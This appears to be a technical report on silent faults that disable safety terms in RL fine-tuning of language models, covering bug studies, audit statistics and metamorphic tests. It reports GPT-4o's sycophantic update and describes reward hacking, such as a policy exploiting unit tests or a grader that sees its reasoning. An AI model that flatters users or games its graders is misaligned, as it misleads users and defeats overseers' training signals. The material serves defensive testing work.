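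In a more recent case, according to Webull, a bug in the training data taught Mythos 5 some undesirable behaviours directly instead of just teaching it to flag them. Anthropic caught and fixed the bug during training.

A faulty mask is one possible cause. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used some environments whose transcripts begin with misbehaviour the model didn't write, to teach the model to admit what went wrong and avoid making it worse. If the mask failed to exclude the prewritten part, training could teach the model to produce that misbehaviour. It is unclear whether Mythos 5's bug was of this kind.

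### GPT-4o and a restraint that other rewards outweighed

A safety term can also lose its effect when nothing is broken. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating each change.

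The main signal was still on, and its coefficient may not have changed. If that signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 points below a candid one, and user ratings add 0.7 points to the flattering answer, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher overall. Normalisation can weaken a signal further. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so adding an independent second signal with the same variance reduces the first signal's effect on the advantage by about 29%.

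OpenAI's evaluations before the release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

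A check on the main signal's coefficient would have passed throughout. To catch a fault like this, a team would also need to declare a minimum for how much the restraint contributes to differences in total reward, and remeasure that contribution whenever it added a new signal.

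## How often safety terms fail without an error

No published study gives the share of RL fine-tuning runs in which a safety term stopped working without an error. Measuring it would require sampling runs at random and checking the safety terms in each one, but the companies that do the most training keep their runs private. The figures that AI labs have disclosed are for episodes within one model's training, not for runs. For example, reward code had access to the reasoning in 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's episodes.

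The available studies count bugs in training software or failures of deployed AI systems. They show that people find silent faults regularly and that a single fault can affect many projects. They don't give the probability that a particular run has lost its KL penalty.

### Bugs that people noticed and reported

Jiang and colleagues collected 88 silent errors before building TrainCheck, a tool that checks training runs against automatically inferred rules. Seventy came from GitHub issues, 16 from discussion forums and two from industrial reports. The researchers searched closed GitHub issues for the words "silent" and "correctness". Across all three sources, they kept only well-documented cases with a known cause and a serious effect.

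User code and training frameworks each caused 32% of the errors. Mathematical operations and hardware caused 12% each, compilers 8%, and other factors 4%. In one case, the user's code created the optimiser before transforming the model, so the optimiser updated the wrong parameters. A team that tests only its libraries would miss errors like this one.

The researchers looked only for silent errors, so the study can't show how common they are. *Ekka* (2026) has the same limitation. It covers 70 issues about silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, a similar engine, and attributes about 19% of them purely to rounding and similar numerical effects. Reading the code for logical mistakes would not reveal those errors.

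Studies that cover bugs of every kind give a better idea of how common silent ones are. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) examines 308 bugs in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, which all split training across many GPUs. The bugs came from closed issues that developers had labelled as bugs and linked to a merged fix. "Incorrect functionality", meaning that a program runs normally but gives wrong output, was among the three most common symptoms, along with crashes and failed builds. For example, a data loader in Colossal-AI kept supplying the same prompts. In an RL run, a fault like that could leave out every prompt the model should refuse. Many of the mistakes were small, and 48% of the fixes changed ten lines or fewer.

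Wen and colleagues cite a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep learning frameworks, in which 24.3% of the bugs produced incorrect results without a crash. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) found 77 silent bugs among 1,168 TensorFlow issues, or 6.6%. This second share is lower partly because it is taken from all the issues the researchers inspected, rather than from confirmed bugs, and includes only silent bugs they could reproduce.

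Selection rules can affect which bugs a study finds, even in the same software. Ma, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems*, studied 849 issues from the same three frameworks as Yu and colleagues. They wanted problems that users had run into, so they excluded issues with linked code changes and issues without comments. The most common problems were setup failures, memory problems and unexpected performance, and the most common remedy, in 37% of cases, was to change versions or dependencies. This sample would leave out most silent faults in a framework's own code, because fixing them requires a code change.

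Older research catalogued faults in deep RL programs in general. According to *muPRL* (2024), the taxonomy in *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) has 11 categories, including a badly chosen exploration rate. *muPRL* built a new taxonomy from developers' posts and kept six of those categories, renaming one. It dropped some of the others because they affected only people who wrote their own RL algorithms instead of using a library.

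These catalogues list possible failures but don't give their frequency. Both also exclude ordinary programming errors, which probably rules out many of the faults in earlier sections, such as the flag that Nash-MD's trainer never set and the missing argument that kept a video from reaching the reference model.

A newer catalogue, *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), does cover RL fine-tuning. It describes failures from runs on small clusters and known problems in the libraries. One silent failure it lists is a missing reward that the software treats as 0. If the missing value were a harm classifier's score, the deduction would be zero and training would continue. Verma doesn't report how many runs had each failure, so this catalogue gives no rate either.

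### A deliberate search for faults

The closest thing to a rate comes from Wen and colleagues, who applied the same checks to 13 combinations of a training framework and a newly released model, whether or not anyone had noticed a problem. They found 32 silent problems, or about 2.5 per combination.

At least 16 of the 32 were in runs that passed checks for stable training. One framework loaded the model gpt-oss-20b with some of its weight matrices transposed. The matrices were square, so shape checks did not catch the mistake. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it still fell, and the run passed.

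Watching whole runs was a poor way to find silent problems. It revealed 21 of the 61 problems before any other method did, but only one of those was silent. Comparing individual parts of training with a trusted reference revealed 29 of the 32 silent problems first.

The average of 2.5 doesn't apply to a typical RL run. Amazon tested models that the frameworks had only recently begun to support, and 28 of the 61 problems were in parts specific to a new model. The search also covered many settings, but a single run uses one set of them, so it would have only some of the problems. The checks compared the loss with the standard loss for supervised training, so they did not test KL penalties, rewards or graders.

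### Incidents in deployed systems

Bajaj classed 19 of 36 AI incidents (53%) as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and someone found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The incidents came from court documents, regulatory filings, company reports, academic papers and the press. The 53% excludes another 14 incidents in the dataset, which are composites based on anonymised company failures.

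The figure is weak evidence about training, because the incidents happened in deployed systems. In one, a lawyer filed a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. The sources also include the inquiry into Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, which wasn't an AI system. Bajaj discusses four silent failures during training, but these are separate from the 36 incidents and aren't a sample of training runs.

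The labels also have weaknesses. Bajaj assigned them all. A second person labelled 20 of the incidents and agreed on the type of failure every time, but did not label whether the failures were silent. Five of the 19 silent incidents are evaluation failures, which Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Excluding that type, 14 of 31 incidents (45%) are silent.

Publicity also affects which failures enter the sample. Brief outages that set off an alarm rarely end up in court, and their absence raises the share of silent failures. Silent failures that nobody discovers are also missing, which lowers that share. The data can't show which effect is larger.

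### How far one silent bug can spread

A bug count treats every bug equally, although one may affect far more runs than another. Even a small mistake can affect many runs, as when a September 2024 change to DeepSpeed introduced a fault in gradient accumulation. This technique saves memory by splitting a batch into micro-batches and adding up their gradients before the optimiser updates the weights.

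Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that when the optimiser ran in CPU memory, it received only the first micro-batch's gradients. The call that copied gradients to the CPU was inside a branch that ran only for the first micro-batch. With eight micro-batches, seven-eighths of the data would have no effect on the update. The fix moved the call out of the branch.

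TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory can run on DeepSpeed, so all three inherited the fault. OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory also had a smaller bug of their own. They averaged the loss within each mini-batch and then averaged the results, which gave too much weight to tokens in mini-batches with few response tokens.

The two bugs distorted published comparisons of ways to teach models mathematical reasoning. The usual approach is supervised fine-tuning followed by RL. Several research groups had proposed "mixed-policy" methods, which combine the two kinds of training, and reported better results. They ran the new methods in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, but some of the supervised baselines came from affected software. The DeepSpeed bug therefore weakened only the baselines. One paper reused another's baseline scores, so the error could spread to groups that had never run the faulty code.

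Limozin and colleagues repeated the supervised training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three random seeds for each version of the code. The scores are averages over six benchmarks.

| Code used for supervised fine-tuning | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| OpenRLHF with the loss averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| OpenRLHF with the optimiser fixed | 53.4 |
| OpenRLHF with both fixed | 54.0 |
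| verl, as an independent comparison | 53.8 |

Correcting the baseline reversed the published ranking. On six mathematics benchmarks, supervised fine-tuning followed by RL averaged 57.0, compared with 53.2 for the best mixed-policy method. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 43.7 and 21.5. The bugs explain only part of the reversal. SRFT, the strongest mixed-policy method on Qwen, had a weak baseline because of its training settings, and the researchers couldn't confirm the exact baseline setup for two other methods.

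One symptom of the bugs was that gradient norms were much lower than they should have been, but this was clear only to someone who ran the same training with other code. Another possible symptom was that earlier papers found Llama couldn't follow the full prompt, so they used a simplified one. Llama could follow the full prompt after correct supervised training, so the researchers suspect that the bugs had left it undertrained and that people had mistaken this for a limitation of the model itself.

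These comparisons measured mathematical ability, not the effect of safety terms. But supervised fine-tuning can also teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and the DeepSpeed bug would discard most of the refusal examples too. If the data loader always placed these examples after the first micro-batch, the model would learn from none of them.

### Why issue trackers mislead

Bug reports omit faults that nobody noticed. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) measured how easily such faults escape notice. They trained agents with PPO on four simulated control tasks and deliberately corrupted the data passing between the simulator and the trainer, for example by replacing rewards with zeros or repeating old observations.

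When a fault affected up to 10% of the values, checking the learning curve caught at most one run in ten. Even when every value was wrong, it caught 33% to 48% of the runs, depending on the task. Most of the agents whose runs passed the curve checks also performed normally in a clean test, so their users would have had no reason to look for a bug. Comparing the simulator's records with the trainer's, step by step, caught every such fault on the three tasks where the researchers tried it.

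Language model training is different in many ways, but there a missing safety term can even raise the reward.

Deliberate searches also find bugs that nobody has reported. According to Wen and colleagues, other people had raised or fixed 34 of the 61 problems that Amazon's search found, so the other 27 were apparently new. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) describes most of the errors it measured as "finite, plausible, and wrong", and users are unlikely to report errors of that kind.

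The number of bugs in a tracker also depends on how many people use and read the code. Yu and colleagues' sample has 168 bugs from DeepSpeed, 131 from Colossal-AI and nine from Megatron-LM, but this doesn't show that Megatron-LM is the safest of the three. In Amazon's later search, 27 of the 61 problems were in code that the frameworks depend on, mostly in Megatron-LM or in the software that connects new models to it. A library with a long list of fixed bugs may be more reliable than one with a short list, because more people have examined it.

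A tracker can also make the problem look worse than it is, because some bugs never affect a real run. GJ98's draft change to TRL dropped a correction, but a later commit restored it before any release. TRL's faulty KL correction took effect only when a user combined three settings, and Bajaj notes that the number of affected runs is unknown. Estimating that number would require knowing how many runs used the affected version with those settings, which a tracker doesn't record.

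### Measuring a team's own rate

A team can measure its own failure rate from its past runs. It should first decide what counts as a fault, such as a term that had no effect or pushed the policy in the wrong direction. It should then list all the runs from a certain period, such as the past year, that were meant to have a safety term on, pick some at random, and check every term in each run's declaration.

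The team has to choose which runs to check at random. Choosing runs that someone already suspects would make the failure rate look too high, and choosing runs with unusually good records would probably make it look too low. The team also needs to have kept each run's code version, settings, some checkpoints and a sample of what the graders received. A run without these records should count as unchecked, not as sound.

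Suppose the team audits 60 runs and finds no faults. The true rate could still be above zero. If a share p of all runs were faulty, the chance of picking 60 sound ones would be (1 − p)^60. At p = 5% this chance is only 4.6%, so a rate much above 5% is hard to reconcile with the result. In general, the 95% upper bound after n clean audits is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a team audits 60 runs and finds no faults, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates this bound well. The team would need 299 audits without a fault to show that the rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. If the team finds one faulty run among the 60, its best estimate of the rate is 1.7%, with an upper bound of about 7.7%.

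This calculation assumes that the audit would have caught any fault in the runs it examined. If it catches a fault with probability d, the equation becomes (1 − d·p)^n = 0.05, and the bound is proportional to 1/d.

| Chance that the audit catches a fault | Upper bound after 60 clean audits |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 4.9% |
| 80% | 6.1% |
| 50% | 9.7% |
| 10% | 49% |

Judging by Gou and Lu's results, an audit that only looks at learning curves could be as weak as the one in the last row. Even if 60 such audits found no faults, almost half of the team's runs could still be faulty.

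Fault seeding can estimate d. Someone puts known bugs into copies of past runs and mixes them with the runs awaiting audit, without telling the auditors which is which. If the auditors catch all 20 seeded faults, d is at least 86% with 95% confidence, and the bound on the rate rises from 4.9% to about 5.7%. The bound on d and the original 4.9% bound each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the 5.7% bound holds with at least 90% confidence.

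The seeded faults need to be as hard to find as real ones. Deleting the KL term is too easy to spot, because the KL curve may disappear with it. Better choices include leaving an adapter on during the reference pass, putting the k1 KL estimator in the loss, and letting a grader see the reasoning in 1% of rollouts.

The bound applies only to the runs on the team's list. Runs often share code, so faults tend to come in groups. A single library upgrade, like the one that set TRL's default β to 0, can affect many later runs, even if the last audit found no faults. The team should therefore repeat the audit after major code changes. It should also check its most important runs individually, since a 5% bound still allows three faulty runs out of 60, and one of those could produce the model the team releases.

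## Metamorphic tests to run before training

Once a team has declared which safety terms must be on, it can test the training code before starting a real run. But nobody knows the correct loss or gradient for a batch of real responses, so the team can't check the code's output against a known answer. This is called the *test oracle problem*. *Metamorphic testing* avoids it by changing the input in a known way and checking that the output changes as theory predicts.

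*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) illustrates metamorphic testing with a program that computes factorials. A tester may not know the value of 20!, but the program's answer for 21 must be 21 times its answer for 20. If it isn't, the program has a bug. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to a 1998 proposal by Chen and colleagues.

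*Gimitest* (2026), a paper on a tool for testing RL policies, points out that a program can satisfy such a relation and still be wrong. A factorial program that always returned 0 would pass, because 21 times 0 is 0. Several of the tests below can also pass trivially, so they need a second check that something changed.

*Prioritization of Metamorphic Relations to reduce the cost of testing* (2022) reports that Murphy and colleagues identified six metamorphic relations and used them to find bugs in three machine learning tools, and that Xie and colleagues used metamorphic testing to detect faults in two kinds of simple classifier. In RL, *Gimitest* and the rule-guided study apply the method to trained policies, not to the code that trains them. This work supports the method but gives no detection rate for RL fine-tuning code. The relations below follow from the algebra and the faults in earlier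 sections.

### Checks on a single batch

The tests that take the least compute need only one fixed batch, a small model with the same architecture as the real one, 32-bit arithmetic and no dropout. Giving every response the same reward helps because it makes all of GRPO's advantages zero, so if the penalty is in the loss, the only gradient left comes from the penalty.

The first test sets the policy equal to the reference model. The k1, k2 and k3 values should then be zero on every token, apart from rounding error. Any other result points to the wrong model or the wrong input, as it does at the start of a real run. The batch has to resemble the real data. Text-only prompts, for example, would not have revealed Open-R1-Video's missing video.

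When the two models agree, the penalty's gradient should also be zero on every sample, and checking this detects k1 in the loss with little extra work. With k2 or k3, the number that multiplies ∇log π_θ is then zero, but with k1 the gradient is ∇log π_θ itself, whatever the reference model is. If both models give tokens A and B a probability of 0.5, the k1 gradient with respect to A's logit is 0.5 when the policy samples A and −0.5 when it samples B. One sample is enough to detect this, but the two values cancel in a batch with equal numbers of As and Bs.

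A trainer that compares the policy with itself would pass both checks. Another test can catch this error by recording the reference log-probabilities, changing the adapter's weights, and recomputing the log-probabilities, which should stay exactly the same. If they change, the adapter is still on during the reference pass. If training doesn't use adapters, changing the policy's own weights instead shows whether the reference model shares memory with the policy.

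This test can pass without checking anything. In a new LoRA adapter, one of the two matrices is zero, so changing only the other leaves their product at zero and the policy unchanged. The tester should therefore confirm that the policy's log-probabilities changed. Recent versions of TRL keep a copy of a trained adapter under the name `ref`, so the tester has to change the adapter being trained, not `ref`.

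The adapter test would not catch a reference pass that also switches off supervised fine-tuning, because the base model stays fixed too. The zero test would catch that error if it starts from the same fine-tuned adapter as the real run.

Next, doubling β should double the penalty's gradient. This test requires the policy to differ from the reference model, which the changed adapter already ensures. The tester should read the gradient before clipping and the optimiser step, since both can rescale it. The test exposes a β that never reaches the loss, as happens in verl when `use_kl_loss` is off. The tester should also check that the gradient is nonzero. If the code computes the KL term with gradients turned off, the term's value doubles on the dashboard while its gradient stays at 0. The test does not expose k1 in the loss, because doubling β also doubles k1's noisy gradient.

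Penalties in the reward need more care because GRPO's normalisation can cancel β. If the trainer subtracts the penalty before normalising, and every response in a group has the same task reward, then the rewards differ only in their penalties. Dividing by the standard deviation removes β, so the advantages are the same at β = 0.01 and β = 1. The tester can turn normalisation off for the test, but β would still cancel in such groups during the real run.

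Existing logs allow a rough check of β without new code. If the trainer makes one update per batch, the logged loss should be close to β times the logged KL value, as it was in the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*. This checks the penalty's value but doesn't check its gradient.

Adding padding should not change the loss. Trainers pad short responses so that all rows in a batch have the same length, and the mask should exclude that padding from the loss. Suppose the tester pads a 100-token response to 400 tokens. If the code still divides the reward part of the loss by 100 but divides the KL part by 400, the effective β falls to a quarter of its declared value. Masks are a common source of silent errors. Verma (2026) devotes a chapter of *What Broke & Why* to a masking bug that silently ruins supervised fine-tuning.

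If the trainer is meant to average over all the tokens in the batch, splitting the batch into different micro-batches shouldn't change the result either. Liger-Kernel pull request 1202 describes a violation. For some types of loss, Liger-Kernel divided by the number of tokens in the current micro-batch, whereas TRL divides by the number in the whole batch. If one micro-batch has 100 response tokens and another has 900, each token in the short one gets nine times the weight of a token in the long one. Refusals are often short, so a fault like this could change how much the model learns from them. The test needs micro-batches with unequal numbers of tokens, because both methods give the same result when the numbers are equal.

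The pull request also adds a metamorphic test, which checks that doubling the token count passed to the loss function halves the loss and its gradients.

The micro-batch test works best when it compares the weights after one optimiser step. DeepSpeed's accumulation bug lost gradients before they reached the optimiser, so comparing gradients at an earlier point could have missed it. Plain gradient descent is better than Adam for this step, because Adam's first step is almost the same size however large the gradient is, which would hide an error in scale.

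### The exact gradient on a small vocabulary

The tests so far check relations between outputs. With a small enough vocabulary, the tester can compute the correct gradient itself, by summing over every token instead of sampling:

∇KL(π_θ‖π_ref) = Σ_y π_θ(y) · log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) · ∇log π_θ(y)

Tang and Munos treat this as the gold standard when the sum is feasible to compute. The tester draws samples from the policy, passes them through the trainer's real loss function, and compares the average gradient with the exact one.

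In the earlier two-token example, where A has a probability of 0.9 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference model, the exact gradient is 0.198. With k2 in the loss, the average of 100 samples is typically off by about 0.04, and the average of 10,000 by about 0.004. With k3 in the loss, the error stops shrinking at about 0.2. In Tang and Munos's toy experiments, the error of the correct estimators also kept falling with more samples, while the error of k1 and k3 in the loss levelled off. Running the test at several sample sizes therefore separates bias from noise without a carefully chosen tolerance.

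A team that deliberately uses k3 in the loss should compare k3's gradient with the gradient of the swapped divergence, which is 0.400 here. Otherwise, the test will fail on every run and people will learn to ignore it.

The same test should also cover reused batches, since Liu and colleagues warn that trainers often put a KL estimate in the loss without the importance sampling that old samples require. Suppose the trainer sampled the batch when A had a probability of 0.9, and A's probability is now 0.95. The exact gradient is 0.140. With k2 in the loss and no importance ratio, the average gradient is 0.248, which is 77% too large. Including the ratio brings it back to 0.140. The two versions are identical on a fresh batch, so a test that uses only fresh samples would pass even if the ratio were missing.

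### A training run with a known answer

A tester can check the result of a whole training run against the formula for the best policy, π* ∝ π_ref·exp(r/β). Take one prompt with two possible one-token answers. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the first answer earns a reward of 1 while the second earns 0. At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds of the first answer by e², or about 7.39, so its probability should settle at 7.39/8.39 = 0.881. At β = 1, it should settle at 0.731. Without the KL penalty, it approaches 1 at both settings.

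A model with a few thousand parameters is large enough, and the run should use the production trainer with as few changes as possible. The table shows where the first answer's probability should end up under various faults. The values come from the formulas and were not measured, and all rows but the last assume rewards without GRPO's normalisation.

| What the code does | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
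| Correct penalty | 0.881 | 0.731 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.809 | 0.707 |
| k1 in the loss | Approaches 1 | Approaches 1 |
| k3 in the reward | Approaches 1 | Approaches 1 |
| No penalty, or the policy compared with itself | Approaches 1 | Approaches 1 |
| Reward sign flipped, penalty correct | 0.119 | 0.269 |
| Correct penalty with GRPO's normalisation, groups of eight | About 0.99 | About 0.9 |

The row with the flipped reward matches the 2019 bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code. The penalty worked in that case, so every test of the penalty alone would have passed.

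A policy with no penalty also passes through 0.881 on its way to 1, so a run that stops too early can look correct. A second run avoids this problem by starting the policy at 0.99 and leaving the reference model at 0.5. The probability then falls to 0.881 if the penalty works and keeps rising toward 1 if it is missing.

Tang and Munos ran a similar test in their toy setting. They started the policy at the reference model, trained it on reward minus the KL penalty, and measured its distance from π*. With correct gradient estimates, the policy moved towards π* and ended closer to it when each update used more samples. With k1 or k3 in the loss, it didn't, and k3 took it to the optimum for the swapped divergence instead. Because the final distance depends on the number of samples, the test needs large batches and a small tolerance.

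When π_ref is (0.5, 0.5), the test would pass code that confused the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, because the two have the same effect. An entropy bonus is a common term that rewards variety in the policy's output and ignores the reference model. With π_ref = (0.2, 0.8) and β = 1, the two give different results: the probability of the first answer should settle at 0.405 under the KL penalty, whereas an entropy bonus would take it to 0.731.

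The tests also need two-token responses, because one-token answers can't show whether the penalty accounts for later tokens. Suppose the first token is A or B, the second is 1 or 2, and the reference model gives each choice a probability of 0.5. The response A1 earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. At β = 0.5, the best policy starts with A 80.7% of the time. A penalty that treats each token separately raises this to 85.3%, because the first token's penalty leaves out the divergence at the second token.

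### How GRPO's normalisation changes the answer

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation changes these values a great deal. As the first answer becomes more common, the rewards in a group vary less, the standard deviation shrinks and the division inflates the reward signal. If p is the first answer's probability, then in very large groups the two gradients with respect to its logit are:

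- Reward: √(p(1 − p))
- Penalty: β · p(1 − p) · log(p/(1 − p))

For any β below about 1.5, the reward's gradient is larger than the penalty's at every value of p, so the probability of the first answer approaches 1 even though the penalty is on and correct. An engineer who expected 0.881 would look for a bug that doesn't exist. The same thing can happen in real runs, because normalisation can make a penalty much weaker than its β suggests.

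Hugging Face documents a TRL setting, `scale_rewards`, that lets users turn the division off. The trainer still subtracts the group's average, which includes the response's own reward. In a group of G responses, this multiplies the reward's gradient by (G − 1)/G. With groups of eight, the correct values become 0.852 at β = 0.5 and 0.706 at β = 1. A tester could easily mistake the second for the 0.707 that k3 in the loss gives without this effect. With groups of 64, both correct values are within 0.004 of the formula's.

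The team will train with normalisation on, so a test with it off doesn't check the configuration they will use. They should run the test again with normalisation on, against an expected value they compute for their own group size.

### Swapping the chain of thought

If the declaration prohibits graders from seeing the reasoning, changing the reasoning should not change their scores. The tester replaces the reasoning in finished transcripts, keeps the answers the same, and grades the transcripts again. This takes more compute than the tests above because every transcript needs at least two calls to the grader.

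A language model may give the same text different scores if it grades it twice. Redwood Research expects that an automatic test could still detect differences larger than this noise. Suppose repeated scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the tester grades 200 transcripts once with the original reasoning and once with the replacement, the average difference has a standard error of 0.05. An average shift of more than about 0.1 is then unlikely to be noise.

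Replacing the original reasoning with random reasoning might raise some scores and lower others, leaving the average unchanged. Reasoning that admits to exploiting the unit tests should shift scores in one direction if the grader reads it. Comparing the spread of the score differences with the spread from grading the same text twice would also reveal effects that cancel in the average.

Some transcripts should have malformed reasoning, such as reasoning that lacks a closing marker because the response ran out of tokens. The code that strips the reasoning is most likely to fail on those transcripts.

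The swap test shows whether the reasoning affects the reward, including by routes that nobody thought to search. The declaration's marker-string check complements it by showing whether the reasoning reaches the grader, even if it doesn't affect the grade.

Testers should run the swap on every environment, not just on a random sample of transcripts. A random sample would have needed at least about 30,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of including an episode with the smaller fault in Claude Opus 4.6. Faults like this come from particular environments, so running a few dozen swaps in each environment before adding it to the training mix should find them with less work. Redwood also suggests focusing some audits on the most influential parts of training, such as the end.

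Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tested graders in a related way, by generating responses with known flaws and comparing a buggy grader's verdicts with a stricter grader's. A deliberately buggy mathematics grader accepted 83% of the wrong responses, mainly because it accepted the right number anywhere in the text. If such a grader received the chain of thought, the policy could earn the reward by mentioning the number there, and a swap would expose the problem. Requiring a marked final answer cut the acceptance rate to 23%, and stricter number parsing cut it to zero on these cases.

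Ray also tested the open-source tools math-verify and jsonschema. Math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses, all of which had the right value in prose but no marked final answer. Ray describes this as a mismatch with the stricter format, so it isn't necessarily a bug in math-verify. Jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it had failed to parse any of them, so this result doesn't show that it can detect wrong calls.

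The swap test can go wrong in the same way, since a grader that crashes and returns 0 every time gives identical scores before and after the swap. A control test catches this by replacing a correct answer with a wrong one, leaving the reasoning unchanged, and checking that the score drops.

### Comparing two implementations

*Differential testing*, which runs the same batch through two programs and compares the results, also works without a known answer. It suits faults that involve the size of the reward part, such as Liger-Kernel's missing vLLM correction, because tests of the penalty alone would not reveal them.

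Implementations of the same algorithm often differ. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025), Hundal, Xiao and colleagues trained agents with five implementations of PPO on 56 video games. Three of the implementations reached superhuman scores in half of their trials, and the other two in fewer than 15%. They traced the discrepancies mainly to differences in the code. When they repeated an earlier study of another algorithm, using a different implementation of it, two of the three outcomes they tested reversed.

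That comparison took about 10,000 GPU hours because it relied on the final scores of trained agents. Comparing the loss and gradient on one batch takes seconds and points to the line of code where the programs diverge. But the two programs have to be independent, and Liger-Kernel pull request 1202 shows how easy it is to miss that requirement.

The pull request would make Liger-Kernel's KL correction match TRL's when the user chooses one importance ratio per response. Liger-Kernel's own test had passed with both per-token and per-response ratios because the plain PyTorch reference code it compared the library with also kept a separate ratio for each token.

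The contributor said both places had the same bug and changed both to match TRL. A second set of reference code, for a faster version of the loss, needed the same change. The extended tests now check the library against TRL's behaviour at both settings.

However, matching TRL doesn't make the calculation correct. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* identifies a mismatch in how GRPO weights its KL term on reused batches. Its corrected term uses a separate ratio for each token, as Liger-Kernel originally did. In an account of TRL pull request 6594, Bajaj also treats the shared ratio as a bug. Liger-Kernel pull request 1202 was still open in April 2026. If Liger-Kernel merges it and TRL adopts the correction, Liger-Kernel's tests will enforce an error that TRL has fixed.

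A metamorphic test could have shown that the two calculations differ without treating either library as the standard. If each token has its own ratio, changing one token's recorded old log-probability should leave the other tokens' KL terms unchanged, whereas a shared ratio makes every KL term in the response change. Comparing both versions with the exact gradient on a small vocabulary then shows which is closer to the intended penalty.

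The same pull request repeats this risk for the VESPO loss type, where the new reference code computes its weights with the same helper function as the library. A bug in that function would affect both sides of the test equally. The contributor also compared the result with a separate version written by hand, and the losses and gradients agreed to within 0.000002. This second comparison is more informative, provided the person writing the separate version works from the formula and not from the code.

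### Seeding faults to test the tests

A test that has never failed may be unable to detect faults. Fault seeding can check for this, just as it can check auditors. Researchers call it *mutation testing* when a tool makes the changes systematically. The table lists faults worth seeding. Predictions marked "Derived" follow from the algebra or the code, and a team should confirm them with a run.

| Seeded fault | Should fail | Should still pass | Basis |
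| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adapter left on during the reference pass | Adapter change; β doubling, because the gradient is zero | Zero penalty at the start | Derived |
| Adapter switched off along with its supervised fine-tuning | Zero penalty at the start | Adapter change; β doubling | Derived |
| Reference model given no video | Zero penalty at the start, with video prompts | Adapter change | Hui-design saw the nonzero start in a real run |
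| k1 in the loss | Exact gradient; known-answer training | Adapter change; β doubling | Tang and Munos for the failures, derived for the passes |
| k1 in the loss, again | Zero gradient at the start | Zero value at the start | Derived |
| k3 in the reward | Exact gradient; known-answer training | Zero penalty at the start; β doubling | Derived |
| β never reaches the loss | β doubling; known-answer training | Zero penalty at the start | Derived |
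| Reward sign flipped, penalty intact | Known-answer training | Every test of the penalty alone | Derived |
| Loss averaged within each micro-batch | Micro-batch split with unequal token counts | The same split with equal counts | Derived |
| Grader sees the reasoning in one environment | Chain-of-thought swap in that environment | Every test of the loss | Derived |

The faults in three of the rows pass the zero test in full, so a team that relied on that test alone would miss them. If a seeded fault passes every test, the team needs to add a test that catches it.

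Published mutation testing of RL programs has mostly judged faults by the rewards of trained agents, a method that can miss many faults. In *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023) trained 20 healthy and 20 faulty agents for each combination of fault, algorithm and simulated task. With PPO, a statistical comparison of the rewards missed 4 of 12 faults on each of the two tasks. The missed faults included adding noise to every reward and repeating old observations at every step. A more sensitive comparison caught two of the four on one task and one on the other. A wrong loss function was obvious in every case.

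A changed coefficient can be harder to detect. In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) seeded faults in the entropy coefficient, which, like β, sets the strength of one term in the loss. With PPO on CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, none of the altered coefficients made a detectable difference to the agents' success. On LunarLander, a harder task, all of them did, but detection depended heavily on the test scenarios. An easy set detected the chosen fault in 10% of the trained pairs, and a set designed to be difficult detected it in 78%.

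These tools can miss disabled safety terms. When a faulty agent did better than the healthy one, Thomas and colleagues discarded the pair and did not count the fault as detected. That rule makes sense for a study of lost performance, but removing a safety penalty can raise the reward, so the rule would discard some faults of this kind.

Newer tools that use AI agents to write the bugs have the same blind spot. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had an agent insert faults into 222 machine learning repositories, producing 6,674 buggy versions. A further step identified the changes that lowered performance. When other agents tried to repair 22 of the repositories, the best model fixed 95% of those with a single bug but only 9% of those in the hardest tier, with about 50 bugs each.

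An agent of this kind could seed safety faults with little effort, but the team would have to score them differently, counting a fault as caught only if a test meant to detect it fails, whatever happens to the reward.

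## Invariant checks at startup and during the run

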